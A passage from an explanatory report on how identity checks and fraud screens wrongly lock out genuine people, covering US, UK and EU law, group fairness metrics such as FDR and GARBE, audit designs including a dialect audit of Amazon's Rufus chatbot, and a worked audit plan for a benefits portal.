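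In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the existing federal employment guidelines unconstitutional. In its view, an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Nearly any identity check would pass that test, since even a badly flawed one keeps some impostors out. The European test is much harder to pass because a less harmful alternative can defeat the employer's case.

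These changes affect federal enforcement more than the statutes themselves. According to the law firm AGG's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*, the Justice Department's opinion leaves the employment statute and earlier court rulings in place, so workers can still sue. California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York have written disparate impact into state law, American Banker reports. On October 29, 2026, two organizations sued to overturn the new credit rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). American lenders therefore face less federal pressure but can't assume that a disparity is lawful everywhere.

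In *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the FTC defends its position by arguing that almost every policy affects groups differently, and that a business can reliably avoid liability only by balancing its results by race. But Lina Khan, who led the agency under President Biden, argued in 2024 that every court to consider the question had accepted disparate-impact claims under the credit statute.

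The FTC's argument has some force against separate thresholds for racial groups, which make decisions depend on race, but it is weaker against most other fixes for a faulty gate. A company can improve the lighting instructions in its app, change suppliers or accept another document without knowing any customer's race. It would still need some racial data to find out whether the change worked.

### The right to human review

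Data protection law gives rejected people rights that don't depend on belonging to a group. Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the country's rules on automated decisions from February 5, 2026. The new rules apply when a "significant decision", one with a legal or similarly serious effect, is made without meaningful human involvement. The operator has to tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and get a human to intervene.

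Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, brings many gates within these rules. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) treats an automated refusal of a benefit as significant, and says that freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can be. It counts human involvement as meaningful only if the person can change the outcome before it takes effect, and occasional spot checks are not enough. So if suspending a payment is itself significant, an agency that does it automatically can't escape the rules by reviewing the suspension a week later.

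Under the draft, a system that only applies a simple rule already set by a human has not made a decision. A bank that automatically holds every payment above $5,000 to a new recipient might therefore not have to offer its customers human review under these provisions, even though a fixed rule can lock someone out as effectively as a learned model.

Selfie checks face stricter conditions because they use biometric data to identify people, which the law treats as especially sensitive. If a significant decision relies on this data and no human is meaningfully involved, the law requires either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. Consent has to be freely given, so a bank that relies on it should offer customers who decline a selfie another way to prove their identity. That alternative would also help people whose faces the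 software can't handle.

A review may come too late for people who need money quickly. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) gives an operator up to a month to act on a request, and two more months if the request is complex. Under the draft, the operator should also explain which factors led to the decision, which is hard to reconcile with the American precautions against data washing. An operator could serve both aims by telling people what kind of evidence would settle the matter, but not which detail failed.

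The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally bans significant decisions made solely by automated systems, with exceptions for contracts, legal authority and explicit consent. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. A bank that routinely follows a supplier's fraud score might therefore still fall under the ban even if an employee gives final approval.

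### Biometric verification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that pick a face out of a crowd, which the Act calls remote biometric identification. But Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so the high-risk duties don't apply to most selfie checks at banks.

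This exclusion looks too broad given the Act's own reasoning. In a passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Act's preamble justifies strict treatment of remote identification by the danger of results biased by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability. Inaccurate software can produce the same bias in a selfie check, where it is likely to lock people out of a service. Stricter rules make sense for scanning crowds, because a false match there can lead to an arrest, but being locked out of a service also does harm.

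Other gates may count as high-risk. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and systems that assess creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. A welfare agency's screen may therefore have to meet requirements that a bank's fraud screen does not.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The duties for systems on the Annex III list now start on December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The amended Act also contains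 *Article 4a*, which lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

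## How to measure and audit lockouts

A gate's error rate usually covers only the people who completed the check. To measure lockouts, an auditor has to start with everyone who needed the service and follow them until they get it or it would come too late to help.

### What to count

Suppose 1,000 sighted and 1,000 blind people have a month to verify their identity online or lose a benefit. All are entitled to it, and those who leave the website find no other way to keep it.

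| Stage | Sighted people | Blind people |
|---|---|---|
| Never start | 20 | 150 |
| Start, but leave because the system gets no usable picture | 30 | 250 |
| Complete the check | 950 | 600 |
| Falsely rejected after completing it | 57 | 42 |
| Corrected in time | 40 | 20 |
| Locked out | 47 | 272 |
| Lose the benefit | 67 | 422 |

The gate locks out 4.7 percent of sighted people and 27 percent of blind people, but in a log of completed attempts, the false rejection rates are 6 percent and 7 percent. The log omits most of the blind people the gate fails because they leave before completing an attempt. Another 15 percent of blind people never start, perhaps because they have heard that the camera step won't work for them. They are not lockouts, since the gate has not rejected them, but they still lose the benefit.

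An operator can count the people who leave partway through by recording every start, the last step each person reached and every request for a new picture. Some of these people will be impostors and others will have been interrupted, so the operator has to contact a random sample to find out why they left. The website has no record of people who never start, so finding them takes a survey or a list of people who need the service.

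Measuring time to correction only on closed cases can understate it, because the longest waits are in cases that are still open. Suppose a bank wrongly rejects 100 customers, corrects 60 cases within a day and 20 more within a month, and still has 20 open after three months. The median wait among closed cases is under a day, but that figure leaves out the 20 customers still waiting. The share of customers still waiting after a day, a week, a month and three months is more informative.

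The loss also depends on how the delay is spread. If ten people each wait one day for $400, the total delay is the same as if one person waits ten days for $400, but the person who waits ten days is more likely to miss a rent payment. Records rarely include these consequences, so an auditor has to ask people how the delay affected them.

### Measures for comparing groups

An auditor can compare false rejection rates or lockout rates between groups in several ways. The simplest are:

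Difference = highest group rate − lowest group rate

Ratio = highest group rate / lowest group rate

Worst-group rate = highest group rate

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2024), the international standard for comparing error rates between groups, gives an example of a system that fails to match 10 percent of one group and 20 percent of another. The difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 2.

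Researchers have also tried to summarize a face matcher's fairness in one number that covers both false rejections and false matches, which let impostors in. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR), which de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2020) introduced in *Fairness in Biometrics*, uses the largest difference between any two groups:

FDR = 1 − [α × largest difference in false match rates + (1 − α) × largest difference in false rejection rates]

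The weight α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much the auditor cares about false matches. A score of 1 means all groups have the same error rates.

In *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) proposed an alternative, the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE). It uses the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality. For n groups with error rates x₁ to xₙ:

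G = n / (n − 1) × (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2 × n² × average rate)

GARBE = α × G for false matches + (1 − α) × G for false rejections

Here 0 is the best score, and 1 means that all the errors fall on one group.

The next table compares two invented systems, with α at 0.5 and equal false match rates in all groups.

| | System P | System Q | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 falsely rejected | 1% | 10% | P |
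| Group 2 falsely rejected | 1% | 12% | P |
| Group 3 falsely rejected | 4% | 14% | P |
| Difference | 3 points | 4 points | P |
| Ratio | 4.0 | 1.4 | Q |
| Worst-group rate | 4% | 14% | P |
| FDR | 0.985 | 0.980 | P |
| GARBE | 0.25 | 0.06 | Q |

System Q wins on the ratio and on GARBE although it rejects more people in every group.

FDR has the opposite weakness, because large disparities barely lower it. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel built a deliberately unfair system that rejected 0.1 percent of one group and 7.1 percent of another at one threshold, and its FDR was still 0.963. When Howard and colleagues calculated FDR for 126 algorithms from a 2019 NIST test, more than 95 percent of the scores were between 0.9 and 1. Differences in false match rates were so small that they typically made up half of the disparity only when α was at least 0.99.

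GARBE scores for the same algorithms ranged more widely, from 0.17 to 0.62, but they depend on how the auditor draws the groups. Suppose a gate rejects 2, 10 and 6 percent of three equally large groups, which gives a G of 0.44. If the auditor merges the first two groups, both remaining groups have a rejection rate of 6 percent and G falls to zero. Howard and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the groups and their sizes along with the score.

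They also suggest comparing algorithms on both accuracy and fairness and discarding any algorithm that another beats on both. This left nine of the 126. The most accurate of the nine missed 0.22 percent of genuine matches and had a GARBE score of 0.54, while another missed 0.38 percent and scored 0.37. The buyer still has to choose between them, and the error rates for each group are more useful for this than the GARBE scores.

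An audit should compare groups at the one threshold that the gate applies to everyone. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel criticize studies that draw a separate accuracy curve for each group, because points at the same height on two curves can belong to different thresholds.

### The margin in the GSA study

A gap between groups can arise by chance, especially when the groups are small. To account for this, the GSA study of identity checks used a bootstrapping method from *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates* (Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues, 2023). The method draws many new samples from a study's own participants to see how much the results vary.

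1. Calculate the false rejection rate for all participants and for each group.
2. Draw participants at random until the new sample is as large as the original. The same person can come up more than once, and each keeps their own results and group memberships.
3. Recalculate every group's rate in the new sample.
4. Record the largest change in any group's rate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 1,000 such changes.
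6. Take the value that 97.5 percent of the changes do not exceed. This is the margin.
7. Call the product inequitable if any group's original rate differs from the overall rate by more than the margin.

Recording only the largest change protects against false alarms. The study compared 13 groups, and if each had an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 49 percent.

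This method can miss real gaps because its margin is wide. The smallest groups largely determine the margin, because their rates vary most between samples, but it applies to every group. Marmot, the most accurate product in the GSA study, had an overall false rejection rate of 10.5 percent and a margin of 4.5 points. If it had falsely rejected 14 percent of a group of 2,000 people, it would still have counted as equitable. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation for that 3.5-point gap, since the standard error for a group that large is about 0.8 points.

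The 97.5 percent cutoff widens the margin further. The recorded changes are absolute values, so a 95 percent cutoff would already limit the risk of any false alarm to about 5 percent. In a police mugshot example by Schuckers and colleagues, the stricter cutoff raises the margin from 0.82 to 0.94 points.

Larger samples make it easier to detect groups that are wrongly rejected more often. Schuckers and colleagues simulated a system that wrongly rejected every group at the same rate, 2.5 percent. With 400 people making ten attempts each, the margin for chance differences from the average was 3.5 percentage points, so a group with twice the average rate could go unnoticed. With 1,200 people, the margin was 1.8 points. Ratios were far less stable because a small group sometimes had almost no errors. The equivalent margin was a factor of 558 with 400 people and 2.9 with 1,200.

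An auditor can set a cap on the rejection rate in advance and require the whole plausible range of each group's rate to lie below it, instead of looking for groups that stand out. If a gate rejects 10 of 200 people in a group, the rate is 5 percent, but the range extends to 9 percent, so the auditor can't conclude that the gate meets an 8 percent cap. If it rejects 20 of 400, the range extends only to 7.6 percent, and the gate passes for that group.

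### Small groups and rare conditions

Bootstrapping fails for a group with no rejections because every resample also has none, so the group's estimated rejection rate is always zero. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow whenever the false rejection rate is close to zero.

If all n people tested pass, a better upper limit for the true failure rate is about 3/n. At a failure rate of p, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. With no failures among 100 people, the true rate may still be about 3 percent, and with none among 30, about 10 percent. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced, including in subgroups by age and sex, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

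A random sample is nearly useless for measuring lockouts among people with rare conditions. If a condition affects one person in 1,000, a study of 4,000 people will include about four who have it. Even if all four pass, the gate could be rejecting half of the people with the condition. An auditor has to recruit people with the condition directly, for instance through patient groups. When the cause is permanent, ten failed attempts by one person are also useful evidence of a lockout, but they don't show how many others have the same problem.

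Combining even a few traits also produces small groups. The GSA study used five racial or ethnic groups, two sexes, three age bands and three bands of skin tone, which make 90 combinations. Its 3,991 participants would average 44 per combination, so even a combination with no failures could have a true failure rate of 7 percent.

Auditing one trait at a time can hide a disparity completely. Suppose a gate rejects 10 percent of women in group A and men in group B, but 2 percent of men in group A and women in group B. If all four subgroups are the same size, women, men, group A and group B all have a 6 percent rejection rate. Since nobody can recruit enough people to test every combination of traits, an auditor has to choose in advance a few that are likely to have high rejection rates.

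### What each kind of audit can show

| Design | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm test on stored images | How many algorithms compare on the same faces | Trouble with the camera, liveness check or exit routes |
| End-to-end trial with volunteers | How often a whole product fails, and at which step | People who don't volunteer or who drop out |
| Operational records | Real refusals, delays and appeals | Which of the refused people were genuine |
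| Paired prompts | Whether a change in wording changes a chatbot's answer | How real users write, and what the answer costs them |
| Complaints and surveys | Unexpected problems and the losses they cause | How common the problems are |
| Random review of refused cases | How many refusals were wrong | People who never started, or whom reviewers can't reach |

Stored images make it easier to isolate a cause, because every algorithm receives the same pictures. Operational records cover the real service but mix many causes, such as poor light, old phones and unusual faces. An end-to-end trial covers more of the service than stored images do, and makes causes easier to isolate than operational records do.

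In the GSA study, Fatima and colleagues included attempts they knew were fraudulent, to check that suppliers had not tuned their products to be lenient.

Operators rarely use random review, although it fills the largest gap in their records. Suppose a gate refuses 10,000 applicants and accepts 190,000. Staff investigate a random 400 of those refused and find that 240, or 60 percent, were genuine, which suggests about 6,000 wrongful refusals. They also investigate a random sample of those accepted and find that 99 percent were genuine, which suggests the gate accepted about 188,100 genuine applicants.

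False rejection rate = genuine people refused / all genuine people = 6,000 / (6,000 + 188,100) = 3.1%

Reviewers should get the refused and accepted cases mixed together, without the gate's decisions. They also need a separate category for people they can't reach. If they confirm that 200 of 400 people were genuine and 120 were impostors but can't reach the other 80, the genuine share could be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent. Counting those 80 as impostors would repeat the mistake that made some benefit agencies overestimate fraud.

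Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a machine learning model to select parents for investigation when they claimed an allowance for looking after a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* analyzes 6,129 investigations from 2017, of which the model had selected 5,082 and the agency had chosen 1,047 at random. The random cases made it possible to estimate how many people in each demographic group had made no mistakes, and so how often the model wrongly flagged them.

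| Comparison | How often the model wrongly flagged people | How often its flags were right |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 1.7 times as often | 0.93 times as often |
| Foreign compared with Swedish background | 2.4 times as often | 1.20 times as often |
| No university degree compared with a degree | More than 3 times as often | 1.19 times as often |
| Below compared with above median income | More than 3 times as often | 1.09 times as often |

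People with a foreign background who had made no mistakes were 2.4 times as likely to be investigated. An agency that looked only at the last column would miss this disadvantage, because flags on people with a foreign background were right more often. Both findings can be true because mistakes were more common in that group.

Lighthouse Reports calculated that the model would pass a fairness test the Social Insurance Agency had designed itself. The test was so lenient that a model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass. The agency did not dispute the analysis but argued that wrongful selection is no disadvantage, since a human investigator makes the final decision. It later suspended the model after Sweden's data protection authority intervened, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

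### An outside audit of Amazon's shopping assistant

Outsiders can audit a chatbot with only an ordinary user's access. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) describe a five-step method: choose a chatbot, collect realistic questions, rewrite them in several dialects, submit them all and compare the quality of the answers. They tried it on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant.

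The questions came from Amazon's announcements, which suggested some to ask and later listed others that shoppers had asked. The researchers rewrote them in five dialects with Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules based on a database compiled by linguists. They also made each version less formal in stages, first removing capital letters, then removing punctuation, and finally adding typos. This produced 720 prompts, 30 for each combination of dialect and formality.

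The researchers typed the prompts into Amazon's mobile app from a new account and cleared the chat history each time. They marked an answer as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or claimed to lack access to information, and as incorrect if it got the facts wrong or didn't point to the relevant text on the product page. The table shows where Rufus did significantly worse than it did with prompts in standard American English.

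| Dialect | More unsure answers | More incorrect answers | More incorrect answers when both versions had typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appalachian English | No | No | No |
| Chicano English | No | No | No |
| African American English | No | Yes | No |
| Indian English | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singaporean English | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Prompts that combined a minority dialect with typos drew the most unsure and incorrect answers, which suggests that Rufus had more trouble understanding a misspelled question when the grammar was also unfamiliar. A typo could also make Rufus misread the question entirely, as when "OLED TVs" became "Olde TVs" and it described their vintage look.

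Much of the trouble came from one grammatical feature. African American and Singaporean English often leave out the verb "to be", as in "This jacket machine washable?" When a question about a specific product included the verb, Rufus answered incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases. When the verb was missing, Rufus searched for other products instead of answering in 25 of 36 cases. Harvey and colleagues conclude that training Rufus on this one feature could greatly improve its service to people who write this way. An average score for each dialect would not have revealed this fix.

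The results for Appalachian and Chicano English don't show that Rufus serves those speakers well. The program that generated the dialect prompts made few changes for Chicano English and left many prompts identical to the standard version. It also changes grammar more than vocabulary. Harvey and colleagues stress that their audit measures bias against computer-generated dialect text, and that questions from real speakers would be better evidence of how Rufus treats them.

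Paired prompts are informative only if dialect is the main difference between them. Earlier audits used tweets in African American English that paid workers had "translated" into standard English. Harvey and colleagues found that the workers had also made the tweets more formal, and that in over 10 percent of pairs the original contained more swear words. A chatbot might respond worse to those originals because of the swearing.

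Typing 720 prompts by hand is slow, so the researchers also tested an automated method. They found a supposed copy of Rufus's instructions online, gave it to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and sent the model 1,620 prompts. On identical prompts, the model matched Rufus more than 90 percent of the time on whether the answer was unsure. The model had no access to Amazon's product information, so the researchers could not check whether its answers were correct. Agreement can also be high simply because few answers are unsure, so an auditor should separately check how many of the original system's unsure answers a copy reproduces.

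### Missing data, closed doors and unusual volunteers

Many operators don't know their customers' race or disability, and some customers would rather not tell them. An operator can ask after the decision, make the answer voluntary and have a separate organization hold the data, so that nobody can use it against the customer. But when too few people answer, as with the British model for benefit advances, a trial with volunteers who report their own race or disability may be the only practical option.

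Guessing a person's group from their selfie is unreliable. ISO/IEC advises against it because the same flaw in a picture can affect both the guess and the match result. For example, if a lens distorts the face, software may misjudge the shape of the eyes and also fail to match the photo, which creates a false link between eye shape and rejection.

Privacy rules can remove the evidence of a mistake. The GSA study required suppliers to delete participants' data within 24 hours, which protected people's documents but would prevent anyone from checking the picture in a later dispute. An operator could delete most pictures, keep the reason for each refusal, and ask a random sample of refused people for permission to store theirs until the audit ends. Published tables may also identify people when a row contains only two of them. With those people's consent, the auditor can describe their cases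 in words rather than hide the problem by merging them into a larger group.

Outsiders often can't get the data. The Swedish agency refused Lighthouse Reports' requests for three years, arguing that disclosure would help fraudsters, so the journalists got the 2017 data from the agency's supervisory body. Disclosing a model's exact rules and thresholds could help fraudsters, but they would learn little from error rates by sex or income. In the United States, NIST's guidelines require identity services to document how they report their performance and to show this document to the organizations that use them. The guidelines recommend publishing a summary but don't require it.

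Outside auditors need more than access to bring about change. Harvey and colleagues point out that an outside auditor can publish findings but can't make a chatbot's owner explain or fix anything.

Volunteers may differ from the people who need the service. Giving more weight to older volunteers corrects for having too few of them, but those who took part were probably comfortable with a smartphone, and weighting doesn't correct for that. Recruiting at clinics, libraries and benefit offices helps. An auditor should also report the false rejection rate as a range, with the low end assuming that every dropout would have passed and the high end assuming that the product would have rejected them all.

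### The international standard

ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in October 2024, sets requirements for measuring how a biometric system's performance varies between groups. Before testing, the auditor has to write down which groups and error rates matter, how large a difference the test should be able to detect, how many people this requires and how the test will record each person's group. Writing these down first makes it harder to choose a flattering measure after seeing the results. The report has to explain how the test conditions differ from real use.

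The standard covers matching errors, failures to acquire an image, and the time a check takes. It does not track what happens to people after they are rejected, so an auditor also has to measure lockouts and how long errors take to correct. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that the standard calls for comparing groups by differences and ratios but prescribes no single fairness score.

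It also leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a difference may be. It names disability, disease and injury as relevant but does not discuss them, although they cause some of the most lasting failures. Age estimation is outside its scope. A revision began in January 2025, according to *Information technology*, a project page of the German standards body DIN.

### A plan for a benefits portal

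Suppose an agency requires 40,000 people a year to renew a benefit through an online portal, which checks an identity document and a selfie. People who fail can ask for a video call. Before collecting any data, the agency and an outside auditor agree that no more than 5 percent of eligible people in any group may still be without their payment 21 days after it was due.

The auditor draws the sample from the list of people due to renew because the portal's log omits those who never start. The agency knows everyone's age and who receives support for blindness. Its records don't identify people with facial differences, so the auditor recruits 40 such benefit recipients through support groups.

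For each person, the auditor records the last step they reached, every refusal and the reason for it, any exit route they tried, when they were paid and what they lost because of any delay. If someone is still unpaid after 21 days, staff phone, write to or visit them to find out whether they are eligible. The results might be as follows.

| Group | People | Eligible but unpaid | Rate | Plausible range | Result |
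|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70, sighted | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 1.3–3.1% | Meets the cap |
| 70 or older, sighted | 400 | 24 | 6% | 4.1–8.8% | Unclear |
| Blind or with low vision | 300 | 54 | 18% | 14.1–22.7% | Exceeds the cap |
| Facial difference | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.8% | Unclear |

The ranges are 95 percent Wilson intervals, which remain usable when a group has no failures. All 40 people with facial differences received their payment on time, but the auditor can't yet conclude that the portal meets the cap for that group. For the older group, the auditor needs a larger sample and more tracing. If staff could not reach ten of the 400, and all ten were eligible and unpaid, the rate would be 8.5 percent.

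The result for blind people already justifies a repair, and the recorded steps show what to fix. Of the 54 who were unpaid, 21 never started the check, 24 could not take a usable picture, six completed the check but failed, and three were waiting for a video call. Even a perfect face matcher would have helped at most those six. The agency therefore adds spoken camera guidance and lets people renew by telephone, then repeats the test with another 300 blind people.

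The telephone route could also let impostors in, so the auditor arranges 100 fraudulent test calls. Even if none succeeds, up to 3 percent of such calls might still get through, and the agency has to decide before the test whether that is low enough. The agency publishes the rates and the number of people in each group. It repeats the audit whenever the supplier changes the software or the threshold, because an update can shift the errors to a different group.
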